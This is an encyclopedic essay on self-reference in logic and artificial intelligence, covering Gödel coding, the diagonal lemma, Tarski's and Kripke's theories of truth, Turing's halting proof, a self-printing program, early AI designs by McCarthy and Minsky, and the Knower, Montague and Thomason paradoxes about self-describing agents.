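# Self-reference in artificial intelligence: why it arrived late and what it matters for in intelligent systems

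## Self-reference in sentences, programs and agents

Self-reference is the capacity of a sentence, a program or an agent to be about itself. The best-known case is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. The paradox is usually attributed to Eubulides in the fourth century BC (*Self-Reference and Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), but it became a mathematical tool only in the twentieth century, when logicians used sentences of this type to prove limits on what a formal theory can prove and on what a machine can compute. The central results date from the 1930s. Artificial intelligence (AI) built on the same mathematics, but its researchers did not begin to treat self-reference as something an intelligent system needs until the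 late 1970s.

Most self-reference is harmless. "This sentence contains four words" is about itself and is false. "This sentence is true" is odd because nothing seems to settle whether it is true, but calling it true or false doesn't lead to a contradiction. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, observes that a contradiction requires negation or something equivalent, such as the "not" in the liar sentence.

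Self-reference covers three things that are easy to confuse. A sentence refers to itself when it contains a name or description of itself. A program refers to itself when it uses its own code as data, for instance to copy or measure it. An agent (in AI, a system that acts on its surroundings using a model of them) refers to itself when it thinks of itself as itself, which takes more than having information that happens to be about it. For example, a robot's records might contain the entry "unit 7 has a flat battery". If the robot is unit 7, the entry is about the robot, but the robot will look for a charger only if it also has the information that it is unit 7, which a person would express with the word "I". *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) allows for this by reserving one constant, 0, as each agent's default name for itself, alongside ordinary names such as "john"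 and "sue".

Self-reference can be direct or indirect. Bolander's essay represents reference as a graph, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it refers to. Direct self-reference is a loop from a thing back to itself, while indirect self-reference is a longer cycle, such as two sentences that each state that the other is true. A language can have a name for every one of its sentences and still contain no cycle, because each name may occur only in some other sentence. But a statement about all sentences also refers to itself. In the same way, an agent's general beliefs about its own beliefs also refer to themselves.

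### Recursion without self-representation

A recursive procedure is not self-referential in the relevant sense, although programmers say that it "calls itself". The factorial function f, for example, is defined by f(0) = 1 and, for larger n, f(n) = n × f(n − 1). A machine computing f(3) comes to the expression f(2), stores the place where it must resume, and starts the same instructions again with the number 2. The name f serves as an address, and nothing in the computation reads the text of f or depends on what that text looks like.

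We can tell the two cases apart by changing a program's text. Adding a comment to the factorial program, or rewriting it as a loop, doesn't change its answers. But if a program's task is to report the number of characters in its own text, adding a comment changes the correct answer. That program needs a representation of itself, which the factorial program doesn't have. A system can therefore be entirely recursive without holding any information about itself.

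### Quotation and coding

To say something about a sentence, one needs a name for it. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gives the now-standard example: the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The words in quotation marks name a sentence, while the same words without them are about snow. Quotation, in this sense, is a language's name for one of its own expressions, and quotation marks are only one way to form it. Tarski also names the same sentence by spelling it out, as the one whose first word consists of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters of the alphabet, and so on for the other words.

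If spelling by numbers works as a name, then a language that can speak only of numbers can still name sentences. This was the discovery of the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931. Bolander's thesis sets out one such code, following a standard textbook. Each symbol gets an odd number: the left bracket is 3, the right bracket 5, the negation sign ¬ is 9, the first constant is 15, the first one-place predicate 51. To code a string of symbols, take the prime numbers in order, raise each to the number of the corresponding symbol, and multiply. The four-symbol sentence A(c), "c has the property A", becomes

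2⁵¹ × 3³ × 5¹⁵ × 7⁵,

a number of thirty-two digits. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who has the number can recover the sentence.

Arithmetic has a term for each number (0 preceded by the right number of "successor of" signs), so a theory of arithmetic can name each of its own sentences with the term for that sentence's code. Below, 'p' stands for the code of p. Operations on sentences, such as substituting a term for a variable or checking that a list of formulas is a proof, become calculations on codes. Even Robinson's Q, a weak theory, can represent every function that a computer can calculate, meaning that it proves the right value for each input. It can therefore represent these calculations on codes, which is all that "describing its own syntax" means.

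### The diagonal lemma

The lemma concerns any theory that contains this much arithmetic. Let P(x) be any property that the language can express. Then there is a sentence β for which the theory proves

β ↔ P('β'),

where ↔ means "if and only if". In words: β is provably equivalent to the claim that β has the property P.

The proof uses an operation called diag, which takes the code of a formula with one open place, fills that place with the formula's own code, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. A computer can carry this out, so the theory can represent it. For brevity, suppose the language has a symbol for diag.

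1. Let α(x) be the formula P(diag(x)).
2. Let β be α('α'), which is the sentence P(diag('α')).
3. By the definition of diag, diag('α') is the code of α('α'), that is, of β. The theory can verify this calculation, so it proves diag('α') = 'β'.
4. Replace diag('α') by 'β' in the sentence of step 2. The result is β ↔ P('β').

If the language has no symbol for diag, step 1 uses the formula "for every y, if y is the result of applying diag to x, then P(y)" instead. Bolander's thesis takes this approach. The proof is then about twenty lines long instead of four, but it uses the same idea.

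For example, let P(x) be "x is an even number". Then α(x) is "diag(x) is even". Call this formula's code a, so that the sentence β is "diag(a) is even". To compute diag(a), we decode a to get "diag(x) is even", put a in place of x to get "diag(a) is even", and code the result. That result is β, so diag(a) is β's own code, b. Hence β holds exactly when b is even. Every code in the scheme above begins with a power of 2, so b is even, and β is true and provable, without paradox.

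The sentence β contains a term for a but no term for b, because the term for b has more than b symbols, and any sentence that long has a code far larger than b. Instead, β contains a recipe for calculating b, so a finite sentence can be about itself without an endless series of nested copies. Whether it is "really" about itself is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not, strictly speaking, but it behaves mathematically as if it were. The proofs that follow use only the equivalence in the lemma, which, according to Bolander's thesis, is the same principle people apply when they reason about a sentence of the form "this sentence has property P".

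### Truth and proof

Suppose a theory had a predicate True for the truth of its own sentences. The least one would ask is Tarski's schema, his snow example made general:

True('p') ↔ p, for every sentence p.

Tarski's theorem is that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove the schema True('φ') ↔ φ for all of its own sentences. The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "not true", gives a sentence λ, the formal liar, for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬True('λ'). The schema gives True('λ') ↔ λ, so the theory also proves True('λ') ↔ ¬True('λ'), a contradiction. The argument holds whether True is a new symbol or a formula built from old ones, so arithmetical truth cannot be defined within arithmetic. In his 1944 paper, Tarski obtained the liar by identifying a sentence by its page and line, so the argument relied on checking what was printed there. He noted that this empirical premise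 is dispensable, and the diagonal lemma replaces it with a calculation.

A reasoning system can become inconsistent through self-reference even if nobody deliberately writes a liar sentence into it. In Bolander's example, a robot moves blocks on a table, and its stored sentences include no information about any striped block. To let the robot know this, its designer adds the sentence φ, "for every sentence about the striped block, I do not know that sentence". The designer counts a sentence as being about a block when it contains the block's name, so φ is itself about the striped block. If the robot knows φ, and what it knows is true, then φ is true of itself, so the robot does not know φ. The stored sentences are now inconsistent, and because everything follows from an inconsistency in classical logic, the robot's knowledge is worthless. The self-reference would have been hard to spot by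 inspecting φ. Bolander repairs this particular case with a more careful definition of "about", but contradictions about knowledge can also arise without such accidents. The Knower paradox of 1960 derives one from a version of the liar sentence with "known" in place of "true".

What happens to the liar when "provable" takes the place of "true"? Unlike truth, provability is something arithmetic can define, since checking a proof is a calculation. Let Prov(x) be the formula "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code x". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which the theory proves

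G ↔ ¬Prov('G').

Suppose the theory proves G. Some number codes that proof, and the theory can prove that it does, so the theory proves Prov('G'). From G it also proves ¬Prov('G'), so it is inconsistent. Now suppose the theory is consistent and proves ¬G. It then also proves Prov('G'), the statement that some number codes a proof of G. But because it is consistent, it has no proof of G, and for each number it can prove that the number does not code one. Gödel ruled out this case with an extra assumption called ω-consistency. Under that assumption the theory proves neither G nor ¬G, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

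J. Barkley Rosser strengthened the result in 1936 so that it requires only that the system be consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic contains a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove, and one can find such a sentence mechanically from a description of the system. Adding that sentence as an axiom settles it, but the enlarged system has another undecided sentence.

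The liar yields a contradiction and G does not, because a sentence can be true without being provable. If the theory is consistent, G is unprovable, and since G is equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable, G is true. Bolander shows the connection between the two sentences by deriving incompleteness from Tarski's theorem. If an ω-consistent theory of arithmetic decided every sentence, its provability predicate would satisfy Tarski's schema, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Without the negation, a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a system proves "if p is provable, then p is true", it already proves p.

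### Programs and their own code

Programs are texts, so they too have codes, and any program can take the code of any program as input, including its own. Alan Turing used this in a 1937 paper to show that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program and input whether the program eventually stops on that input.

Suppose a program H solved the halting problem. We could then use H to build a program G (different from the sentence G above) that takes the code of a program A and runs H to find out whether A halts when given its own code. If H outputs "no", G halts. If H outputs "yes", G enters an endless loop. Now suppose G is given its own code. If G halts, H must have output "no", which means that G does not halt. If G does not halt, H must have output "yes", which means that it does. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Giving a program its own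 code plays the same role here as diag did for formulas, and reversing H's output plays the role of the negation in the liar.

In this proof, G receives its own code as input from outside. The recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can use its own code without receiving it this way. Despite its name, the theorem provides more than recursive calls like those in the factorial program. For any computable procedure f that takes a program's code and an input x, there is a program e that, given only x, does what f does when given e's code and x.

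The construction again follows the diagonal lemma. For the code p of any two-input program, let s(p) be the code of the one-input program that runs p with p itself as the first input. Let q be the code of the program that computes f(s(p), x) on inputs p and x, and let e be s(q). Running e on x runs q on inputs q and x, which yields f(s(q), x) = f(e, x).

The simplest application is a program that prints itself: let f ignore x and return the code it receives. An English version is the instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it ends up with the instruction. In the programming language Python two lines are enough:

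```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second inserts the template into itself. The marker %r inserts the text with its quotation marks, \n starts a new line, and %% becomes a single %. The output is exactly the same two lines. As with β, the program contains a quotation of one part and a rule for rebuilding the whole, rather than a full copy of itself.

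In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case gives a more physical example, in which a robot with a transparent front stands before a mirror, sees its own mechanism and program, and copies the program onto a board beside it. Because the copy is outside the robot, there is no infinite regress, and the robot can use this complete low-level description of itself in any way that an algorithm could. Case also reports a result by his student Jim Royer on control structures, which direct the course of a program. Neither self-reference nor the ordinary "if … then … else" can replace the other, but together they are enough to construct every control structure.

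A program can have its own complete code and still have no general method for working out what that code will do. Kleene's theorem gives a shorter proof of Turing's theorem: if H existed, one could write a program that obtains its own code, runs H to check whether it will halt, and then does the opposite of what H predicts.

### Tarski's hierarchy and Kripke's gaps

Tarski argued that the liar paradox requires both ordinary logic and a "semantically closed" language, meaning one that contains names for its own sentences and the word "true" as applied to them. He thought a change of logic was not worth discussing, so he gave up closed languages. Instead, he defined truth for one language, the object language, only in a second, richer language, the metalanguage. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a third language, and so on. Each language in this hierarchy has a truth predicate that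 applies only to sentences of the languages below it. The liar sentence would have to apply a truth predicate to a sentence of its own level, so none of these languages can express it. Tarski believed that science lost nothing essential by giving up closed languages.

The hierarchy rules out some ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which Nixon states that all of Jones's utterances about Watergate are true, and Jones states that most of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, so the hierarchy has no place for the pair. Yet the two statements are nearly always unproblematic. They produce a paradox only if everything else Jones said about Watergate is true and exactly half of what else Nixon said about it is false. Whether a sentence is paradoxical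 can thus depend on facts that its form does not reveal, so a rule based only on form will forbid many harmless sentences.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a theory of truth*, therefore kept a single truth predicate and dropped the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. His construction starts with a language in which "true" is undefined for all sentences. "Snow is white" already has a truth value, so at the next stage "'Snow is white' is true" acquires one, and a stage later so does the sentence that calls that one true. Assigned values never change, and after infinitely many stages the process reaches a point where it assigns no new ones. At that point the language has its own truth predicate, in the sense that p is true exactly when True('p') is true, and false exactly when True('p') is false. The liar never receives a value and falls into a truth-value gap. However, the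 language cannot express that the liar is undefined. If it could, one could form "This sentence is either false or undefined", and the paradox would return. Kripke himself conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", since describing the gap requires a metalanguage.

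## Why early artificial intelligence did without it, 1950 to 1975

Kripke published his theory of truth in 1975, when AI was about twenty years old. AI researchers had Gödel's coding, Turing's halting proof and Kleene's recursion theorem from the start, yet their programs hardly ever contained a description of themselves. How late this makes AI depends on whether we count proposals or working systems. In 1950 Turing wrote about machines that work on their own programs, and two founders of AI described more ambitious designs in 1958 and 1965. Working systems that represented their own reasoning did not appear until 1976.

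The theory took even longer. In 1985, the computer scientist Donald Perlis was still arguing, in *Languages with Self-Reference I*, that a proper treatment of beliefs and concepts depends on self-reference. By 1994 the subject was established enough to have a 36-page chapter in a handbook of logic for AI, Perlis and Subrahmanian's *Meta-languages, reflection principles, and self-reference*. Even in 2008, in the keynote address *There's no me in meta*, Perlis called the notion of self that common-sense reasoning would need "as yet foggy". The gap of some eighteen years between the first design and the first working systems therefore needs explaining.

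### What Turing, McCarthy and Minsky proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) responded to the claim that no machine would ever be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0 has that equation as its subject matter, and that a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense. It might help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its structure, or observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Turing expected all this in the near future. In each case the machine uses its own code or performance as data, which doesn't require it to think of itself as itself.

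Arthur Samuel's checkers program soon did something similar on a small scale. It adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position, and it remembered past games to avoid repeating moves that had lost. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought this kind of learning was easy because the programmer had anticipated the changes. He wanted a program that people could improve by telling it things. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes his design, which he called the Advice Taker. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates his talk on it to November 1958, although McCarthy's reprint gives December 1959.

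The Advice Taker was to store facts and goals as sentences of logic and act on what it deduced from them. McCarthy's example is getting to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(car, home) and want(at(I, airport)), and rules about where one can walk and drive. The program should deduce from these that it can walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

The program refers to itself before this deduction, when it has to choose which of its many stored sentences to reason from. At the start, a "main list" contains only the goal. A routine inspects the list and records that its only statement has the form want(u(x)). This observation is a sentence about another sentence. The program combines it with a few standing orders to deduce where to look for relevant facts. It would thus use a representation of its own state to direct its reasoning, which later researchers called reflection.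 McCarthy wrote the observation in English because he had not settled on a formalism for such statements, and he intended to formalise the rest before anyone started programming. When he returned to the design in 1976, he was still explaining how such a program might work.

Marvin Minsky, with whom McCarthy planned to design the Advice Taker, used models to explain self-knowledge in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). He called A* a model of A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions that interest B about A. A person's model of the world includes a model of that person, which Minsky called M*. You can consult M* to say how tall you are, but to say what kind of thing you are, you have to make a general statement about M*, and for that you need a model of M*, called M**. Minsky used this to explain why people believe that they have a mind as well as a body. M* has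 one part for the body as a physical object and another for goals and social life, with no clear boundary between them, and people who describe their own M* report that division. He expected intelligent machines to be just as confused about mind and matter, and thought that the strength of their convictions would be evidence only about their models of themselves.

He also gave a practical reason for building self-models. To solve advanced problems, a machine must plan by breaking a problem into parts and allocating its effort among them, so it must be able to represent and analyse its own goals and resources. But he could not say how a model and a model of that model should fit together in a program. Each in some sense contains the other, and he concluded that "contained in" was too crude a notion to describe their relationship.

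The clearest statement of what was missing is McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, a draft from December 1976. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, which in his account can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, but does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. He observed that the machines people had found useful to build "rarely have beliefs about beliefs", and that programs would need such beliefs to reason about what knowledge they lack and where to get it.

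The heating in his own house showed what could go wrong without them. The upstairs was too hot because a stuck valve kept the controller from shutting off the hot water there. The controller had no information that its attempts were failing, so it could neither report the fault nor adapt to it. The family adapted by turning the whole system off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together, which the controller was also physically capable of doing.

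McCarthy also distinguished several levels of self-awareness. At the most primitive level, one can nearly always observe or control some quantities, such as the positions of one's joints. The next level requires a term "I" for a persistent object that has a location, as other objects do. Above that, "I" is one actor among others, and at the highest level predicates such as "believes", "wants" and "can" apply to "I". The Advice Taker's premises about the airport are at the second level because they give "I" a location but include no other actors and don't describe what "I" believes.

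### A missing telephone number

Suppose a program from about 1970 stores facts as sentences and plans by searching for actions that together achieve its goal. We ask it to telephone Mike. It has stored Ann's number, 4127, and the fact that Mike is in the directory, but not Mike's number. Dialling requires a number, so the program cannot complete a plan.

A person would know to look up Mike's number, but this planner has no basis for choosing that action. It selects actions for the changes they make in the world as the program describes it, and Mike's number is the same before and after the lookup. The lookup changes the information the program has, but the program has no sentences about that information. The programmer cannot solve this by listing "Mike's number is 5309" as the effect of looking it up, because writing that sentence requires already having the number.

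If the program could describe its own knowledge, it could reason as follows:

1. I do not know Mike's number.
2. Mike's number is in the directory.
3. If someone's number is in the directory and I look it up, I will know it.
4. If I know someone's number, I can dial it.
5. So I should look up Mike's number and then dial it.

McCarthy had been trying since at least 1971 to formalise how a program reasons about knowing a telephone number. In the draft note *Knowledge of Telephone Numbers* (1976), he required an intelligent program to reason that once it looks a number up in a telephone book, it will know the number. His formalism treats the thing known as a term such as "telephone(Mike)", not as the number itself. If the thing known were the number, and Mike and Mary shared a telephone, ordinary logic would allow a program that knew Mike's number to conclude that it knew Mary's, even if it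 didn't know they shared a telephone. So the program needs quotation, or some other way to keep the descriptions "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" apart.

Sentence 1 causes the most trouble. A program can easily check whether it has stored an entry for Mike and ask for the information if it is missing. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* counts this as a simple case of introspection. But a missing entry does not establish that the program doesn't know the number. If it has also stored the fact that Mike has the same number as Ann, it can deduce 4127. To establish sentence 1 in full, the program would have to show that nothing it has stored implies Mike's number, and Church and Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every question of this kind. In practice the program must rely on a weaker claim, also about itself, for example that a search of a certain length found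 nothing.

A programmer could write an instruction to open the directory whenever an entry is missing. The Advice Taker's design has a similar rule for locations. A goal of being somewhere triggers a routine that finds out where "I" is, even if the program already has that information. Such rules work only for cases the programmer anticipated. A rule for opening the directory doesn't help when Mike isn't listed there but a colleague might have his number.

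### Paradox, limits and Lucas's argument

Perhaps nobody built such a program for so long because self-reference had a bad reputation. Logicians had used it mainly to derive contradictions and prove limits, so a designer might reasonably have wanted to keep it out of a program.

There is some evidence for this. In a 1976 draft, McCarthy recommended restricting the language used to ascribe beliefs, to avoid the paradoxes that the logician Richard Montague had published in 1963. Perlis wrote in *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988) that Montague's result and a later one by Richmond Thomason "diverted research" towards modal logic, which puts an operator such as "the agent believes that" in front of an unquoted sentence. But these results came too late to influence the programs of the 1950s. They also left researchers with a way to express beliefs about beliefs, because a modal operator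 can go in front of a sentence that already contains one. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published a modal logic of knowledge and belief in 1962.

The people who proposed self-models did not think paradox was an obstacle either. Minsky saw no paradox in a machine that has a complete description of itself, and added that it could use the description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Such a machine cannot analyse each of its steps as it takes them, because it would never get past the first, but given enough memory it can examine a recorded earlier state in full detail. McCarthy acknowledged that self-prediction "smells of paradox", because a program that predicted its own action before taking it could then act differently, but he concluded only that self-simulation is necessarily slow.

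Both men could also cite a constructive use of self-reference older than AI. In the 1940s and early 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that builds a copy of itself in an imaginary world of simple cells. It follows the instructions on a tape to build the new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy. It therefore uses the tape twice, much as the self-printing Python program uses its template.

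The Oxford philosopher John Lucas also used Gödel's theorem to argue directly against machine minds, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Suppose someone claims that a certain machine is an adequate model of a human mind. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S. If S is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove. But a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that G is true. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, and since the same argument applies to any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

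The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a year earlier, is that Gödel's argument shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. S can usually prove this conditional too, since the reasoning behind it is itself arithmetic on codes. To assert G, the person must know that S is consistent, and nobody has shown how a person could know that for a system complicated enough to model a human mind. Lucas thought that anyone who offers S as a model of a rational mind is committed to its consistency, but assuming consistency for the sake of argument isn't the same as knowing it, and people can be inconsistent themselves.

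Turing had already considered the objection in 1950, in terms of machines instead of formal systems. In his version, machine A is asked whether machine B will ever answer "yes" to any question, and B is built to run A on this same question and then do the opposite. As in the halting proof, A either gives a wrong answer or gives none. Turing replied that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free from such limits. He added that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all of them at once, and that other machines might be cleverer than that person. Lucas answered that he needed to beat only the machine his opponent put forward, but he would still have to know that the machine is consistent.

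Lucas's argument is a weak explanation for the delay. It appeared after McCarthy had presented the Advice Taker, and Minsky's later paper discusses possible paradoxes of self-modelling without mentioning Lucas's argument. Its conclusion that a machine cannot match a mind also doesn't explain the delay, because a machine can represent its own goals and gaps in knowledge without matching a mind. The argument even depends on the machine's formal system being able to describe its own proofs.

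### The cyberneticians

Researchers in cybernetics took up self-reference in the same years. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and its basic idea is feedback, where the result of an action affects the next one. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois from 1958 until the mid-1970s, came to argue for a "second-order" cybernetics that includes the observer in the system under study, so that a theory of observers must also apply to the people who construct it. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who had built adaptive teaching machines in the 1950s, developed a theory of learning as conversation, in which learners show that they understand a topic by teaching it back and explaining how they arrive at their answers. In 1975 the biologist Francisco Varela published *A Calculus for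 Self-Reference*, a logic with an additional value for expressions that contain themselves.

This is evidence against the idea that paradox had made self-reference disreputable everywhere. However, the cyberneticians were largely interested in circularity, which doesn't require a system to represent itself. For example, if we start with any positive number and repeatedly take the square root, the results approach 1, which is its own square root. Von Foerster was interested in processes like this, which settle on a value that reproduces itself. But the calculation contains no description of itself, and neither does the recursive factorial program. Likewise, McCarthy's heating system had plenty of feedback but no information about its stuck valve. Pask's learners do have to describe their own reasoning, but they are people. A program that could plan how to get Mike's number would also have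 needed a notation for what it knows, and the work on feedback and circularity did not supply one.

### Closed problems and the missing notation

The choice of problems explains some of the delay. In checkers the whole position is on the board, so a program never has to act to learn a fact about it. A theorem prover likewise starts with all its axioms. McCarthy noted in 1976 that AI programs still worked only in limited domains, such as particular games, particular logical systems and restricted subjects of conversation. The dates also fit this explanation reasonably well. When McCarthy and Hayes (1969) considered a program that acts in the world at large, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, they said that its designer must commit to a view of what knowledge is and how a program obtains it.

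But some researchers had seen the need before that. In 1958 McCarthy presented the Advice Taker, which was meant for ordinary life, including trips to the airport. Minsky (1961) listed planning as one of the five main problem areas of AI in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, and four years later he argued that serious planning requires a machine to represent its own goals and resources. That is true even for a puzzle with no missing facts. Closed problems therefore explain how the existing programs could work without self-description, but not why the researchers who wanted it did not build it.

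Early programs did without self-reference partly because of how programmers wrote them. McCarthy compared the Advice Taker with the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, and with Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. Both worked on formulas, but their heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, were part of the code. To make either program try simpler formulas first, for example, someone had to rewrite the code. Neither program could accept the advice as a sentence or work out for itself that the advice would help. McCarthy wanted to state the heuristics in the same language as the facts, so that the program could reason about both.

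Early programs did have access to their own code, because computers kept programs and data in the same memory. McCarthy thought introspection should in principle be easier for a program than for a person, because a program's entire memory is open to inspection. Some operating systems already computed a checksum of themselves every few minutes to check that no fault had altered them. McCarthy's programming language Lisp, which he and Minsky planned to use for the Advice Taker, gave programs and data the same form, so a Lisp program could take apart another Lisp program or itself.

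Programmers lacked a useful way to describe what their code was doing. A checksum can reveal that an instruction has changed, but not that the program is pursuing a hopeless goal or has no telephone number for Mike. The designers' remarks throughout the period point to this difficulty. In 1958 McCarthy had no formalism for a sentence about the main list. Minsky wrote in 1965 that an adequate analysis of models within models would need "much more advanced ideas" about how to represent information processing symbolically. In December 1976 McCarthy attributed the lack of interesting introspection to the undeveloped state of AI, since programmers did not yet know how to make a program look at itself in a useful way.

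## Proofs that a self-describing knower contradicts itself, 1960 to 1980

The designers of early programs had no useful way to describe what a program knows, but by the early 1960s logicians had two notations for statements about knowledge. Between 1960 and 1980, a series of proofs showed that an agent using the more expressive notation contradicts itself if it also satisfies some ordinary assumptions about knowledge or belief.

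### Two ways to write "the agent knows p"

In the predicate treatment, "knows" is a predicate like "is even", and it applies to a name of the known sentence, as in K('p'). In the operator treatment, K is a modal operator that goes directly in front of the sentence, like a negation sign, as in Kp. This difference in notation affects what an agent can say.

A predicate applies to anything that has a name, so a variable can take the place of the quoted sentence. "John has a false belief" becomes

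∃x (B(John, x) ∧ ¬True(x)),

where B stands for "believes", ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∧ means "and". If we replace "John" with the agent's name for itself, the formula means "some of my beliefs are false". Ordinary modal logic can express neither sentence, because an operator needs a sentence after it and the variable x is only a placeholder for a name. For any particular p, an operator language can state that John believes p and that p is false. To cover everything John might believe, it would have to join infinitely many such statements with "or".

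Any sensible agent should accept that some of its beliefs are false, but it can't support this by giving an example from its own current beliefs. "I believe that the shop is open, and it is not open" is absurd, and so is every other sentence of that form.

In a practical example from Bolander, a software agent named Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to gather information about cool jazz on the internet. Their reports show that Bill has been everywhere Sue has been, so Ole concludes that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. He needs to question only Bill and can give Sue another job. Because Ole's conclusion is about everything Sue knows on the subject, he could not write it down using operators unless his designer had added a special one for "knows at least as much as".

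Conversely, a predicate language can express everything an operator language can, by putting the known sentence in quotation marks. It can also distinguish between knowing one sentence and knowing another that is logically equivalent. In the usual interpretation of the operator, an agent knows p if p is true in every possible world that the agent cannot rule out. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so an agent that knows one must know the other, even if nobody has proved them equivalent. A knowledge predicate applies to the quoted sentences themselves, which are different objects, so an agent can know one without knowing the other.

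General statements about beliefs can also be expressed without quotation, in a modal logic with variables that stand for propositions, the things that sentences express. Holliday and Pacuit (2016) give the example "Ann believes that there is some false proposition that Bob believes" in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*. Bolander also considered a richer modal logic as a possible remedy, but noted that such logics were not very well known.

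### The Knower paradox

In 1960 the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox about knowledge. They started from the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces an examination on a day that the pupils will not know in advance, and the pupils seem able to prove that no such day exists. According to Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1988), Kaplan and Montague reconstructed this puzzle as a variant of the liar paradox.

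Bolander's version of the paradox uses the sentence S, "Mr X does not know S". Suppose Mr X knows S. Nobody can know something false, so S is true, which means that Mr X does not know S. This contradicts the supposition, so Mr X does not know S. That is what S states, so S is true.

We have found a true sentence S that Mr X cannot know, much as Gödel's sentence G is a true sentence that a consistent theory cannot prove. This is not yet a paradox, and someone else, Mr Y, can know S without difficulty. The paradox arises when Mr X follows the same argument. He has then proved S, and if proving something is a way of coming to know it, he knows S, which contradicts our proof that he does not.

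### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Montague turned this reasoning into a theorem about formal theories. He was interested in necessity, but the proof works equally well for knowledge. In the form that Perlis gives, the theorem has two premises:

- What is known is true: K('p') → p, for every sentence p.
- What is proved is known: if the theory proves p, it also proves K('p').

No consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma can satisfy both. The lemma gives a sentence κ that is provably equivalent to "κ is not known". The theory then proves each of the following:

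1. κ ↔ ¬K('κ'), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K('κ') → κ, because what is known is true.
3. K('κ') → ¬K('κ'), from 1 and 2.
4. ¬K('κ'), from 3, since a statement that implies its own negation is false.
5. κ, from 1 and 4.
6. K('κ'), from 5, because what is proved is known.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

Neither premise leads to a contradiction without the other. A predicate that applies to no sentence satisfies the first, since K('p') is then always false. Provability in a consistent theory of arithmetic satisfies the second but, by Löb's theorem, not the first.

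The second premise may seem too strong for a real agent, since it requires the agent to know everything the theory proves, including what it proves about that agent. Bolander therefore replaces it with three narrower assumptions: the agent knows the theorems of arithmetic, it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and it knows that what it knows is true. The contradiction returns because the agent can go through the proof itself. It knows line 1 by the first assumption and line 2 by the third. Lines 3 to 5 follow by logic, so the agent knows κ, but we can still prove from outside that it doesn't (line 4).

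These principles are all much weaker than Tarski's schema for truth. If K satisfied that schema, the agent would know every truth. Bolander remarks that AI researchers were never much worried that this is impossible, since no realistic agent knows everything. Montague's theorem worried them more because its premises seem to describe any competent knower.

### Thomason's theorem

An obvious response is to settle for belief. A robot's stored sentences may be wrong, so we could drop the claim that they are true and call them beliefs. In 1980 the philosopher Richmond Thomason proved that this isn't enough. His result, as Perlis states it, concerns an agent that believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and satisfies four conditions:

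1. If it believes p, it believes that it believes p: B('p') → B('B('p')').
2. It believes that if it believes p, then p is true: B('B('p') → p').
3. It believes every logically valid sentence.
4. If it believes "if p then q" and believes p, it believes q: B('p → q') → (B('p') → B('q')).

Such an agent believes every sentence of its language. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe δ". The agent believes δ ↔ ¬B('δ') because it knows arithmetic, and it believes B('δ') → δ by the second condition. From these it concludes ¬B('δ'), as in lines 3 and 4 of Montague's proof, and then δ. Since it now believes δ, by the first condition it also believes B('δ'). This contradicts its belief in ¬B('δ'), and from a contradiction it can deduce any sentence.

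Being fallible doesn't keep an agent from contradicting itself, because the four conditions don't require its beliefs about the world to be right. The second condition requires only that the agent consider its beliefs true. A robot that met all four would believe that Mike's number is 5309, that it is not 5309, and that it is every other number.

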